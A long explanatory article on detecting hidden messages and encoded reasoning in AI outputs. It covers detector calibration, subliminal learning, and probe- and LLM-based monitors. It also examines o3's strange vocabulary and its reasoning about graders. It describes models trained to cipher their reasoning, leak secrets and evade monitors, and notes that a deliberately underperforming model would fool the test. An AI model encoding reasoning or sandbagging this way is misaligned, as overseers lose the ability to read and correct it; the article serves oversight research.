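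A related model may decode a cipher better than a stronger, unrelated one. When Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write its traces in a cipher, sentinels based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than those based on the newer GPT-5. They suggest that models from the same family may partly decode each other's ciphers, or that stricter safeguards may have limited GPT-5. In the coin experiment, giving a sentinel more time to reason also reduced the gap, because the sentinel decoded the codewords.

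A weaker sentinel can make the gap negative. The researchers disguised some of the words in a trace before showing it to the sentinel, while the receiver saw the original. When they disguised few or no words, a small sentinel gained more from the trace than the larger receiver did, because it could solve fewer problems alone and had more room to improve. With such a sentinel, a small amount of hidden information could go unnoticed because the sentinel's larger gain would offset the receiver's advantage from that information.

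Cues that any reader can understand should not produce a positive gap, and in another loan experiment they did not. The researchers trained a model to write negative summaries for English applicants and positive ones for Welsh applicants without mentioning nationality. The loan decisions depended on nationality, and the model predicted them correctly about 88 per cent of the time using its own summaries. The untrained base model did just as well with the same summaries. It gained about 22 percentage points, compared with 11 for the trained model, because it had done worse without them, so the normalised gap was −1.

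The summaries clearly influenced the decisions, and the trained model was in effect using their tone as a code. Any capable model can recognise that tone, but a human reviewer might overlook it, so the absence of a positive gap does not mean that the text is harmless or the decision fair.

### What the gap depends on

The result depends on the task the auditor chooses. Anwar and colleagues disguised the words in some mathematical traces but left the numbers unchanged. They also inserted remarks into some traces to suggest that the model knew it was being tested. The gap stayed near zero when the task was to predict the answer to the problem, because the numbers were enough, so an auditor who tried only that task would have found nothing. It rose sharply as more words became unreadable when the task was to detect the remarks.

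The researchers recommend using a set of tasks based on specific threats. They also prove that no finite set is complete, because a text could always contain information that is useless for every task in the set but useful for another. Even a well-chosen task can miss hidden information that becomes useful only later, or only together with a fact that the auditor left out of the test. A receiver that deliberately does badly during the test would also reduce the gap.

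The measure depends on how useful the hidden information is, rather than how much there is. A single bit that tells the supplier to raise its price could produce a large gap, while a long message irrelevant to the task would produce none. A watermark that only identifies the model would usually go undetected too. This is mostly an advantage for an auditor who wants to prevent a particular kind of harm, but someone who wants to know whether a text contains any hidden message needs other tests as well.

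The formula also uses the best score each reader could achieve, which an auditor can only estimate from the prompts they try. If they underestimate the sentinel's best score, the gap will be too large and may cause a false alarm. If they underestimate the receiver's, they may miss a real code.

This happened in the experiment with six codes. The gap was positive for all of them, between 27 and 52 percentage points, including those that the paraphrasers had failed to remove. But about a third of one of the largest gaps came from unfamiliar writing, much as the labelled blocks had reduced Claude's accuracy without removing any code. The encoded summaries were longer and more hesitant than those the sentinel had learned from, and its accuracy on them was 48 per cent, compared with 68 per cent on ordinary summaries. When it rewrote each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose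 to 65 per cent.

A positive gap does not show that anyone hid anything on purpose, because the sentinel may just be less capable than the receiver. Anwar and colleagues suggest trying several sentinels of different abilities, since a gap that persists with very capable ones is harder to explain that way.

### Lists of numbers that pass on a preference

A monitor can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss as noise a text that affects its reader. The best-known example is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* the following year. They gave a language model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of owls, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's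 more often than it had before the fine-tuning.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with openly available models. They used 10,000 lists for each trait and repeated the fine-tuning with five different random seeds. The effect appeared again, and some of the results were dramatic. A Qwen model that learned from the lists of a teacher fond of Donald Trump named Trump as its favourite politician in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for a model trained on ordinary lists.

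Reading the lists would not have revealed this. Some numbers, such as 123 and 678, were unusually common in lists from a teacher with a preference for pandas. But they were equally common in lists from a model with no special preference, so the peaks came from how the model produces random numbers. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of list apart. In pairs with one list of each kind, it scored the panda list higher 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

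That is practically useless to a monitor who judges one list at a time. But the student learns from thousands of lists, and small differences add up. If the researchers had tested the classifier on 10,000 lists of each kind, a result of 53 per cent would have been about seven standard errors above chance. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) gives some direct evidence that such differences matter. It replaced every number in the teacher's lists with a random draw from the numbers that the teacher tended to write first. This destroyed any order in the lists, yet 40 to 92 per cent of the effect remained for several small models.

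### How controls showed that the effect was real

Fine-tuning on any list of numbers might change a model's favourite animal, so a student's new preference for owls could have nothing to do with hidden content. The original experiment and its replication therefore both included a control student, which received the same training on lists from a model without that preference. If training on any such list caused the change, both students should have changed in the same way.

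Another possibility is that a student becomes more likely to name owls, for example, whichever animal its teacher loves. To test this, Cloud and colleagues also trained students on lists from teachers that loved other animals. According to van der Weijden and colleagues, this had almost no effect for all but one or two of the animals. Some overlap is expected, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up traits related to the teacher's own. The important comparison is therefore whether the teacher's own trait increases more than the others.

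The filter might also have missed an open reference to the animal, such as a number with a well-known meaning. In that case, a student built on a different base model should have picked up the trait from it too. But *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that most of Cloud and colleagues' attempts to pass traits between different models failed. The signal seems to have worked mainly on students that shared the teacher's base model, like a code that only some readers know. However, later work found that ordinary language, unlike numbers, can carry a trait between different kinds of model.

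### When the effect disappears

The replication also found almost no effect in the Ministral model. Qwen students became less likely to name an elephant, dog or tiger after training on lists from teachers that loved those animals. Lists of chess moves worked too, but generally less well than lists of numbers.

The researchers expected shorter numbers to weaken the effect, because a single digit can carry only 3.3 bits, while a number between 0 and 999 can carry up to about 10. Instead the effect became stronger, so the capacity of the lists did not predict how strongly they would affect their reader. The researchers suggest that a smaller choice of numbers concentrates the signal.

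*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traced the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small addition to it. The effect was strongest when this addition was of medium size. It disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model, and they did not find it in Meta's Llama 3.1 at all.

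The effect also depended on the system prompt. At the best setting for one trait, a Qwen student trained with the model's standard system prompt mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when that prompt was present. Without the prompt, it mentioned them in 13 per cent, not much more than the 9 per cent for a model with no such training. A tester who left out the system prompt would probably have concluded that the lists were harmless.

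Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning fragile, and their results make it a less likely danger for developers who fine-tune whole models. The effect is still real, because the student's preferences do change under the right conditions. The researchers also cannot tell how far their explanation applies to the original experiments with OpenAI's models, since OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

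The lists are hard to classify under the definition of a covert signal. The researchers told the teacher to love an animal and to continue some numbers. They did not tell it to hide anything, and nothing suggests that it tried to. The preference seems to have reached the student as a side effect of how the two models work. A developer would still want to keep such lists out of the training data, but they don't prove that the teacher was sending secret messages.

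## How is a detector calibrated, and what does finding nothing show?

The earlier calculations assumed a false positive rate and a sensitivity, but someone with a new detector has to measure both. The tester finds the false positive rate by running the detector on clean outputs and recording how often it raises an alarm, and finds the sensitivity by planting hidden messages in other outputs and recording how often the detector catches them.

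### Clean outputs from the right place

The clean outputs must resemble the material the detector will inspect, because a detector can do well on one collection and badly on another, as Stegdetect did with camera photographs and eBay images. But real material is an imperfect control, because some of it might contain hidden messages.

One solution is to run the detector on the real material and check every flag by hand. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes such a test of a program that searches documents for hidden instructions to AI models. The researchers ran it on all 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference whose organisers had reported hidden instructions in some of them. The program flagged three papers, all false alarms caused by misreading unusual letters or very small print. That is a false positive rate of about 0.09 per cent, although with so few cases the true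 rate could easily be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.27 per cent.

This works because a person can read a flagged passage and see whether it contains an instruction. Suspected encoded reasoning is harder to check.

A tester who knows what the hidden message should be can use a wrong message as the control. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) told language models to hide short phrases in ordinary answers, then used a program to check whether each phrase could be reconstructed from the text. For 1,500 of the texts, they gave the program an unrelated phrase instead, and it found no matches.

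A detector that raises no false alarms in a test may still have a false alarm rate above zero. If the true rate is *f*, the probability of no false alarms in *n* clean cases is (1 − *f*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *f* is about 3/*n*. With no false alarms in 1,500 clean cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.2 per cent. Tailor and colleagues warn that their control does not give a general false positive rate for other messages or texts.

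Establishing a very low false positive rate therefore takes a lot of clean text. The company with ten messages in a million outputs needed a rate of about 0.0009 per cent for half its flags to be real. Demonstrating that rate would take about 330,000 clean outputs with no false alarms.

### Tracer images

Provos and Honeyman used planted signals when they searched eBay images for hidden messages. Many computers shared the work of guessing passwords, and a faulty one would have reported nothing, just like a working one with no messages to find. The researchers therefore put tracer images, which contained messages with known passwords, into every job. The search found those passwords, so broken software was not the reason it found no others.

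The tracers tested only the password search. The researchers added them to the search after Stegdetect had chosen which images to pass on, and the dictionary presumably contained the tracers' passwords. The researchers tested Stegdetect separately, on messages hidden in their own photographs. It missed about 2 per cent of those hidden with a program called JSteg, a much smaller share than for JPHide or OutGuess.

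A monitor of AI outputs can test a whole search by planting signals before the first step and not telling the reviewers which outputs contain them. The number of planted signals limits how precisely the test can measure the search's sensitivity. If the search finds all 20 of 20, its sensitivity could still be as low as 86 per cent, because a search with that sensitivity would find all 20 about 5 per cent of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

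### Sensitivity depends on the size of the signal

Large signals are easier to detect than small ones, so one sensitivity figure is not enough. The tester should first use clean outputs to set the threshold at a chosen false positive rate, and then keep it fixed. Next, the tester should plant signals of several sizes in other outputs, record the share of each size that the detector flags, and plot this share (the sensitivity) against signal size.

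Consider the earlier example of a cover with 10,000 random ones and zeros, where every 500 altered digits raise the count of ones by one standard deviation. If the detector flags a high count of ones and its false positive rate is 0.1 per cent, the threshold is 3.09 standard deviations above average. The sensitivities are then:

| Altered digits | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 500 | 2% |
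| 1,000 | 14% |
| 1,500 | 46% |
| 2,000 | 82% |
| 2,500 | 97% |

The curve starts at the false positive rate, because a message of size zero is a clean text. A looser threshold raises the whole curve. At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, the detector would catch 64 per cent of messages that alter 1,000 digits, instead of 14 per cent. The sensitivities of two detectors can therefore be compared only at the same false positive rate.

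The kind of signal can matter more than its size. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) tested one detection system on 104 clean texts and on versions of the same texts with messages hidden in three ways. At a strict setting, the system flagged one clean text. It caught all 104 texts with messages in invisible characters and 51 of the 104 in which every token carried a bit, but only one of the 104 that hid one to four bits in the choice of synonyms.

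The overall sensitivity was exactly 50 per cent, which happens to describe the second of the three kinds of message well, but not the other two. The system flagged synonym messages no more often than clean text. This mattered because the researchers also had a program that rewrote suspicious texts. Rewriting every text destroyed 103 of the 104 synonym messages, but rewriting only the flagged texts destroyed just one.

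The false positive rate is also uncertain. One flag among 104 clean texts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.02 to 5 per cent. A company that tested a million clean outputs could therefore get anywhere from about 200 to 50,000 false alarms.

### Why a balanced test set misleads

A test set in which half the texts contain hidden messages makes it easy to calculate accuracy, the share of texts the detector classifies correctly. But accuracy on such a set gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed message, even though false alarms matter far more in a search for rare messages.

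Suppose two detectors are each 90 per cent accurate on a balanced set, and a company runs both on a million outputs, 100 of which contain a message.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 0.01% |
| Accuracy on a balanced set | 90% | 90% |
| Real messages flagged | 90 | 80 |
| Clean outputs flagged | 99,990 | 100 |

Nearly half of B's flags are correct, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 of A's. Measuring accuracy on the company's actual outputs would not help much either, because a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.99 per cent of the time.

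Another common score, F1, combines sensitivity with the share of flagged texts that actually contain messages, and that share depends on the mix of texts in the test. Dimgba and Williams report an F1 of 0.893 for their system, but they point out that flagging every text would have scored 0.857, because three-quarters of their test texts contained messages. The setting chosen for the best F1 also flagged 35 of the 104 clean texts.

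### Asking a language model

A monitor can also ask a language model whether a text seems to hide something. This needs no knowledge of the code, and the model can explain its answer. The model is still a detector, and its error rates depend on the texts and the question.

Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, measured these rates for GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model. They asked the model to rate from 1 to 10 whether a text contained anything that did not serve the task and seemed to be there for another reason. They counted a score above 3 as a flag. With three versions of the question, each for a different kind of text, the model flagged between 1 and 6 per cent of clean answers from existing datasets. It flagged at most 0.5 per cent of answers it had written itself.

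The researchers were comparing large groups of texts, so a false-alarm rate of 6 per cent was acceptable. In a search of a million outputs, the same rate would produce about 60,000 false alarms.

The researchers also planted obvious signals, such as a row of unexplained digits at the start of mathematics answers, and the model flagged 96 per cent of those answers. But it flagged text containing some subtler codes no more often than clean text. Schulz and colleagues conclude that a low score shows only that a text does not look out of place to a strong model that does not know the code.

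The wording of the question can greatly change the result. One version had the model judge only whether the text recognisably kept track of whether a running total was odd or even, and ignore anything merely strange. On the same mathematics answers, this wording lowered the average score for the planted digits from 8.7 to 1.8 and the share flagged from 96 to 6 per cent. False alarms on the clean answers fell from 6 per cent to none. The narrower question was reasonable for the experiment that used it, but it made the model much worse at detecting planted digits.

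Mentioning hidden information may make a model more suspicious, but the evidence is less clear. For one formatting code, the model flagged 36 per cent of texts under the only version of the question that mentioned hidden information, and 9 and 24 per cent under the other two main versions. But the texts also differed in length and in how much they encoded, so the wording may not explain the higher rate. A fair comparison would use the same texts for every version of the question, including texts with and without hidden information.

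### Suspicious or illegible text

A detector asked to rate how strange a text is measures strangeness, even if the researcher wants to find hidden messages. Tailor and colleagues used a monitor instructed to look for unusual, suspicious or unrelated content. Its top score, 10, was reserved for obviously unnatural text and answers unrelated to the task. An answer about gardening to a question about tax could therefore score 10 even if it contained no hidden message.

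Tests of legibility have a similar problem. *CLORE* (2026) asked three language models what percentage of a mathematical reasoning trace was illegible or irrelevant, counting corrupted text, nonsensical use of symbols and digressions. This is a sensible way to find out whether a person could follow the trace, but it does not test whether the model that wrote it could use the parts a person couldn't follow. Anwar and colleagues advise against depending on such ratings because oddness is an unreliable sign of hidden content.

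A suspicion score can still be useful if hidden messages make text look odd. Tailor and colleagues compared scores for texts containing hidden messages with scores for ordinary answers to the same tasks. They report the AUC, the probability that a random text with a message scores higher than a random clean one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. For two groups of texts from the same model, the AUCs were 0.98 and 0.72.

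The reported results do not include a false positive rate at any threshold, and one cannot be calculated from the AUC alone. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, then at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, an AUC of 0.98 would mean a sensitivity of about 42 per cent, and an AUC of 0.72 a sensitivity of about 1 per cent. Each comparison also had only about 65 clean answers, so even a result with no false alarms could not have shown that the false positive rate was below 4.6 per cent.

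### Looking inside the model

Some detectors examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, instead of its outputs. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) trained models to leak a secret from the prompt in their answers. They then trained a probe, a simple program that tries to recover the secret from the activations. The probe was up to 33 per cent more accurate on the leaking models than on the original ones. This result compares two kinds of model and does not show how many ordinary outputs would cause a false alarm.

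In June 2026, *Now You (Still) See Me* turned this idea into a test with a fixed threshold. The researchers trained five models to leak secrets and examined each with two kinds of probe. They ran the probes repeatedly on the original models to set the threshold at a 5 per cent false positive rate. Because wrongly flagging a model can have serious consequences, they flagged one only if it exceeded the threshold at every layer they examined.

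Each probe flagged four of the five leaking models, and together they flagged all five. Counting a flag from either probe gives two chances of a false alarm, so the combined false-alarm rate could be close to 10 per cent. Five detections out of five are also consistent with a sensitivity as low as 55 per cent, and that figure assumes the five models were a random sample of leaking models, which they were not.

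The 5 per cent refers to whole models, not individual outputs. The paper's main results include no false positive rate for ordinary outputs, or for models fine-tuned for an innocent purpose, such as writing medical letters. A company would need the second rate most, because the models it wants to check have usually had some extra training. Good results on planted signals are also little evidence of how the detector would perform on a model that has learned in training to avoid it.

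### An upper bound from finding nothing

A search that finds nothing can still limit how common messages are. Suppose a share *b* of outputs contain a message, and the search finds and confirms a share *s* of those messages. Each output then produces a find with probability *bs*, and the probability of no finds in *n* outputs is

(1 − *bs*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*nbs*)

This equals 5 per cent when *nbs* is ln 20, or about 3. The 95 per cent upper bound on the base rate is therefore

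*b* ≤ 3/(*ns*)

If the base rate were any higher, the search would have found at least one message more than 95 per cent of the time.

For the eBay search, *n* is two million. Finding a message required two successes, because Stegdetect had to flag the image and the dictionary had to contain its password. If Stegdetect caught 40 per cent of messages and a quarter of passwords were guessable, *s* is 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.1. The bound is

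3/(2,000,000 × 0.1) = 1 in 66,667

or about 1 in 67,000. Up to 30 of the two million images could have contained a message without making the result surprising.

The 40 per cent figure is the low end of Stegdetect's sensitivity to JPHide in the researchers' tests. At the high end, 85 per cent, the bound would be about 1 in 142,000. But Stegdetect may have worked less well on eBay's images than on the test photographs, and its sensitivity also fell for smaller messages.

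The password figure is a bigger problem because it comes from a 1990 study of passwords in general, and people who hide messages may choose stronger passwords. If only 1 per cent of their passwords were guessable, the bound would be about 1 in 2,700, and if none were, the search would give no bound.

The calculation also treats the images as independent. If one person hid messages in 100 images with the same strong password, the search would miss all 100. Two million images therefore provide less evidence than the formula implies.

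Even under these assumptions, the bound covers only messages hidden with JPHide, the only program for which the researchers completed the password search. They also restricted the search to images between 20 and 400 kilobytes.

For AI outputs, a monitor should likewise calculate a separate bound for each kind of signal. Suppose a search of a million outputs had the sensitivities that Dimgba and Williams measured at their strict setting, and careful checks showed that every flag was a false alarm. The bound would be about 1 in 163,000 for messages that used every token, but about 1 in 3,200 for those hidden in synonyms.

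### When nobody can check the flags

The formula needs a way to confirm a find, such as a correct password. Without one, a search will produce flags even if there are no messages, and the monitor has to compare the share of outputs flagged, *r*, with the false positive rate. Since *r* = *bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*, the estimated base rate is

*b* = (*r* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 90 per cent flags 1 per cent of 10,000 clean outputs and 1.02 per cent of a million outputs under test. Dividing the difference between the two rates by the sensitivity minus the false positive rate gives 0.0002/0.89, or about 1 message in 4,500 outputs. But a sample of 10,000 leaves the false positive rate uncertain by about 0.2 percentage points either way, which is ten times the difference between the two rates. The result is therefore consistent with anything from no messages to about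 one in 400 outputs. Testing another million outputs would barely narrow this range, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small clean sample.

A negative result for a text multiplies the odds that it contains a hidden message by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*), where *s* is the detector's sensitivity and *f* is its false positive rate. With a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the odds fall to about a tenth of what they were. If the sensitivity is no higher than the false positive rate, as with the synonym messages, the odds do not fall at all.

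### Messages the detector cannot see

The experiments by Tailor and colleagues produced a misleading null result. They told Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to hide a phrase in each of 400 answers using binary code. Their original program looked for the phrase written out in ones and zeros, and found it in none of the answers. If they had assumed the program could detect every message, the formula would have given an upper bound of 3/400, or 0.75 per cent, on the share of answers containing a hidden message.

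Yet when the researchers gave Gemini the answers and the encoding rule, but not the phrases, it recovered the correct phrase from 331 of the answers. The model had evidently represented the code in less obvious ways. After studying the texts, the researchers added checks for features such as word length, which raised the number of messages their program could reconstruct from 3,331 to 4,037 across all 7,200 answers in the study.

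Models recovered another 946 phrases that the expanded program could not find. Tailor and colleagues therefore say that failing to find a message in a text does not show that it has none. The original program's sensitivity was zero for the 400 binary answers, so no number of additional answers would have produced a valid bound.

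## What did earlier alarms about hidden signals in model outputs turn out to be?

In 2022 two computer scientists, Giannis Daras and Alexandros Dimakis, reported that DALL-E 2, an OpenAI model that makes pictures from descriptions, seemed to have a hidden vocabulary in which apparent nonsense had meaning. When they asked for pictures with writing in them, the model drew nonsense such as "Apoploe vesrreaitais". When they entered those words as a description, it often drew birds.

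A word with a meaning should keep that meaning in a new sentence, and critics tested whether these words did. Benjamin Hilton put them in longer descriptions and found that adding something as ordinary as an art style could completely change the subject of the picture. Other readers noticed that "Apoploe" resembles the scientific names of bird families, such as Apodidae (swifts) and Ploceidae (weavers). A model trained on many captioned photographs of birds could link fragments of such names with birds without having a language. Some of the nonsense words did produce the expected pictures fairly often, so the remaining dispute was over whether a few unreliable associations should be called a vocabulary.

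### Unusual spaces in essays

In April 2025 a firm called Rumi noticed unusual characters in text from o3 and o4-mini, two new OpenAI models. Some of the spaces between words were narrow no-break spaces, which look like ordinary spaces but have a different character code and prevent a line break. Aragon Research's *Unseen Marks* reports that these characters appeared particularly in longer outputs such as essays, and that Rumi took them for a watermark. OpenAI told Rumi that they were a "quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning".

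Aragon Research thought the no-break spaces were placed too systematically to be random. That is probably right, but it doesn't favour a watermark over ordinary typography, which would also place them systematically. In *New ChatGPT Models Seem to Leave Watermarks on Text* (2025), a Hacker News discussion, several readers pointed out that the characters appeared where a careful typesetter might put them. The characters joined the parts of "2.5 billion", "Title I" and "FY 2025", which look bad when split across two lines. One reader had often used no-break spaces in the same way.

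Suppose an essay has 800 spaces, 20 of them where a rule of typography calls for a narrow space, and all ten of its narrow spaces are among those 20. If the model had placed the ten at random, this would happen about once in 10¹⁷ essays. The pattern is therefore not due to chance, but the typographic rule explains it without any hidden signal.

The typographic explanation doesn't rule out a watermark either, since a developer could choose to put one only where it looks natural. But it does limit how much information the spaces can carry. If the model uses a narrow space at every suitable place, the words determine where the spaces go, so the most a reader can learn from them is which model wrote the text. If a text has 20 suitable places and the model uses a narrow space at only some of them, the choice could carry up to 20 bits. The examples readers discussed can't settle which is the case,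 because they show only places where a narrow space appeared. To find out, someone would need to count the suitable places that lack a narrow space, then check whether the choice depends on anything, such as the user or the date.

Users got the model to leave out the narrow spaces by asking it to, and developers later did the same with GPT-5. If separate software had inserted the spaces after the model finished writing, asking the model should have made no difference. The model therefore seems to have learned to write them, which fits OpenAI's explanation. But OpenAI did not identify the reward or the training data responsible, so nobody outside the company can check the rest of its account.

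Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, still suspects that OpenAI marks text with unusual characters, but accepts that the company's explanation may be right. Goedecke suspects this because a text editor sometimes flagged some or all of the spaces in passages copied from ChatGPT. If every space in a passage really was unusual, typesetting could not explain it. But Goedecke gives no counts, and one saved passage of that kind would be better evidence than a recollection.

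### A hidden marker that was real

Goedecke also had a confirmed case in mind. In June 2026 an independent developer known as Thereallo took apart the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Malwarebytes, a security company, reports that one function altered the harmless-looking line "Today's date is 2026-06-30." depending on the computer's time zone and the address to which the program sent its requests. Goedecke says that the program replaced the apostrophe with a lookalike, and that Anthropic later backed away from the practice. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes it as an allegation that the marker was meant to identify users in China or behind Chinese proxies.

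The marker was in the prompts that the program sent to Anthropic, and the model did not create it. The evidence was much better than for the narrow spaces because the code contained the rule that linked each setting to a character, so nobody had to guess a decoder or calculate a p-value. Someone who had seen only the apostrophes could reasonably have attributed them to a word processor.

Some hidden signals are watermarks that have been publicly announced. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that Anthropic puts patterns into the text of models launched in the European Union after 2 August 2026 to comply with EU rules, and that it does so everywhere it offers Claude. A monitor who finds a faint statistical regularity in text from one of these models should first check whether it is the announced watermark before looking for a more sinister explanation.

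### The odd words in o3's reasoning

The argument over o3's reasoning traces has lasted longer, and the evidence is harder to interpret. The traces often use words like "disclaim", "vantage", "overshadow", "illusions" and "marinade" where they make little sense in English. Many of the published examples come from a 2025 study by Bronson Schoen and colleagues, who tested whether training could stop models from scheming (secretly pursuing their own aims).

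Schoen and colleagues compared how often words such as "marinade" and "overshadow" appeared with how often they appear in ordinary web text. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) gives two of their figures. "Marinade" was 8,344 times as common as in web text when o3 answered science questions, and 6,943 times as common in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. For "overshadow", the ratio reached about 60,000.

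Figures like these rule out chance, but they can sound more dramatic than they are because the words are so rare on the web. If "marinade" were one word in five million there, a rate 8,344 times as high would be one word in 600. Web text is also a weak null model for a reasoning trace, because ordinary working notes would contain "let's compute" far more often than the web does.

The difference between the two kinds of task is more useful. If o3 used these words to hide its reasoning from people, they should appear more often in alignment tests, where people are more likely to be checking the trace. "Marinade" was slightly less common there. As 1a3orn acknowledges, a model could disguise such a pattern by using the words everywhere, but that would take remarkable consistency. The figures are decent evidence against deliberate concealment, at least for this word.

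### What different explanations predict

Concealment is one of six possible causes that 1a3orn lists. The causes can overlap, and a habit that starts for one reason can persist for another, but they lead to different predictions.

| Possible cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The words form a more efficient language | Removing them hurts performance a lot, and their frequencies follow Zipf's law |
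| They are by-products of successful reasoning | Removing them hurts little or not at all |
| They are filler that gets the model out of a rut | They come in long runs, and removing them hurts somewhat |
| They hide reasoning from people | They are more common when people are likely to be checking |
| The model's language drifts at random | Training it to write plain English costs nothing |
| Two learned habits interfere with each other | They appear mainly on unusual questions and do not increase greatly during training |

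The second cause is that reinforcement learning makes everything in a successful trace a little more likely, including steps that did nothing to produce the answer. If o3 happened to repeat a word just before solving a hard problem, training would have rewarded the repetition along with the solution.

A Zipf-like curve would hardly support the first explanation, because random typing also comes close to Zipf's law. The Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded its R1 model for keeping to one language in its traces and found that this slightly reduced performance, which is some evidence against pure drift. But R1 was a different model with a different problem, mixing languages.

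Three of the explanations predict different results if the words are removed, but that experiment is hard to run and to interpret. Outside researchers cannot edit o3's traces, and Schoen reports that the vocabulary does not appear in gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI has released for anyone to run. Arun Jose, who studied unreadable traces in other models, also points out that performance could drop just because the edited text is unfamiliar to the model. Deleting messages between agents has the same problem.

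Some published traces from GPT-5 contain rows of dots. A commenter on 1a3orn's article counted them and found that nearly every row had exactly 16. A row length that never varies cannot carry a message, but the organisation that published the traces had cut some of the dots. The dots might still help the model by giving it more computation before the next word.

### o3 before its safety training

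In March 2026 OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, which examined o3 at a stage before any safety training. "Metagaming" is their word for reasoning about graders and overseers outside a task's scenario. They tracked the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" across checkpoints of the model in five test scenarios. All four were rare at first, but as training went on, o3 used them more often and increasingly to refer to something outside the scenario, such as a hidden grader.

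The meaning of "Redwood" broadened in a similar way. It is the name of an AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, but o3 used it for almost anything to do with deception, evaluation or alignment. Across the five scenarios, the model wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

This is the best evidence that words in o3's traces acquired new meanings. The comparison is between versions of one model on the same tasks, so differences in subject matter or between unrelated models cannot explain the change. The words also recur, so a reader can test a guess about what "scoreboard" refers to. The main limitation is that all five scenarios encourage a model to think about oversight, so the rates do not show how common such words are on ordinary tasks such as bookkeeping.

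Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to do a lot of reading by hand to find these words, because "scoreboard" and "aggregator" look harmless. "Disclaim" and "illusions" are much easier to spot, and they often appear in strange repeated strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions". Schoen later reported that these loops were far rarer before the safety training, and concluded that the training had caused most of them. OpenAI had fine-tuned o3 on example traces during that stage, which Schoen had not expected to make o3's traces harder to read. OpenAI has released only a few transcripts from before the safety training, so outsiders cannot measure the difference.

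So the strangeness that first drew attention seems to have at least two sources. The training that made o3 more capable shifted the meanings of some words, and later training added most of the empty repetition.

### The Sudoku test

A forum user tested how o3 responds to its own odd words by inserting stray phrases into a request for a new kind of Sudoku puzzle. When the phrases included "disclaim marinade disclaim illusions", o3 started on the puzzle without commenting on them. When they included "glitch quantum glitch syntax" instead, o3 wrote that this was probably a stylistic choice. The user guessed that o3's odd words are a kind of padding that pushes the model's internal state in some direction but has no meaning as language.

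The result was interesting but did not hold up well when another user tested it. That user repeated the request with the "glitch" phrase, and o3 mentioned only the use of fewer digits "for a more glitchy feel". The user also tried near-synonyms of the odd words, such as "renounce sauce renounce visions", which produced only a confused comment about "renouncing references".

One problem is that the random words were easier for o3 to connect to the request, since a Sudoku can have a "glitch" theme but hardly a "disclaim" theme. Each user also reported only one or two runs and saw only a summary of the trace, so a remark could easily have been left out. Models also learn from web pages full of menus and broken links, so ignoring stray text is often right. A proper test would need many requests, with control words as rare and as irrelevant as the odd ones.

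The first user soon found evidence against the padding theory in the published transcripts. Of 114 occurrences of "marinade", 100 were in the same phrase, "they parted disclaim marinade". If the words were pure padding, there would be no obvious reason for their order to be fixed. The repetition also means the 114 occurrences are far from independent, so a word's total count can depend heavily on a few repetitive traces.

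Other uses follow normal grammar. In one trace, o3 wrote that a developer's rule "overshadows user instruction", which is easy to understand even though most people would have written "overrides". But when a user asked o3 to explain a typical string of the words from the stranger passages, it failed.

### Useful shorthand or flawed training?

Schoen thinks that the repeated loops almost certainly serve no function, but that many other uses of the odd words do. Schoen compares o3's traces before safety training to the hurried notes a person keeps on a phone, in shorthand that has drifted until nobody else can read it. Rewarding a model for correct answers does not keep its language close to ordinary English, so Schoen expects such drift unless a developer does something to prevent it.

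Two critics, who write as nostalgebraist and 1a3orn, agree about the loops but see o3 as an unusual case. nostalgebraist attributes its style to a "janky" training process and points out that models from many other companies write much more readable traces. Some of those models are more capable than o3, so good reasoning doesn't require the odd vocabulary. 1a3orn thinks a better training method would have made o3 easier to read and more capable.

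Schoen replies that the other companies may have trained their models to write readable traces, deliberately or not. Anthropic, for example, accidentally let the grader see the reasoning during part of training. A model can also pick up a readable style from the older traces it is trained on at the start.

nostalgebraist objects that this makes Schoen's view impossible to refute. An unreadable trace counts as evidence for drift, while a readable one only shows that somebody must have intervened. And in the one case where the intervention is known, OpenAI's safety training of o3, the traces became harder to read.

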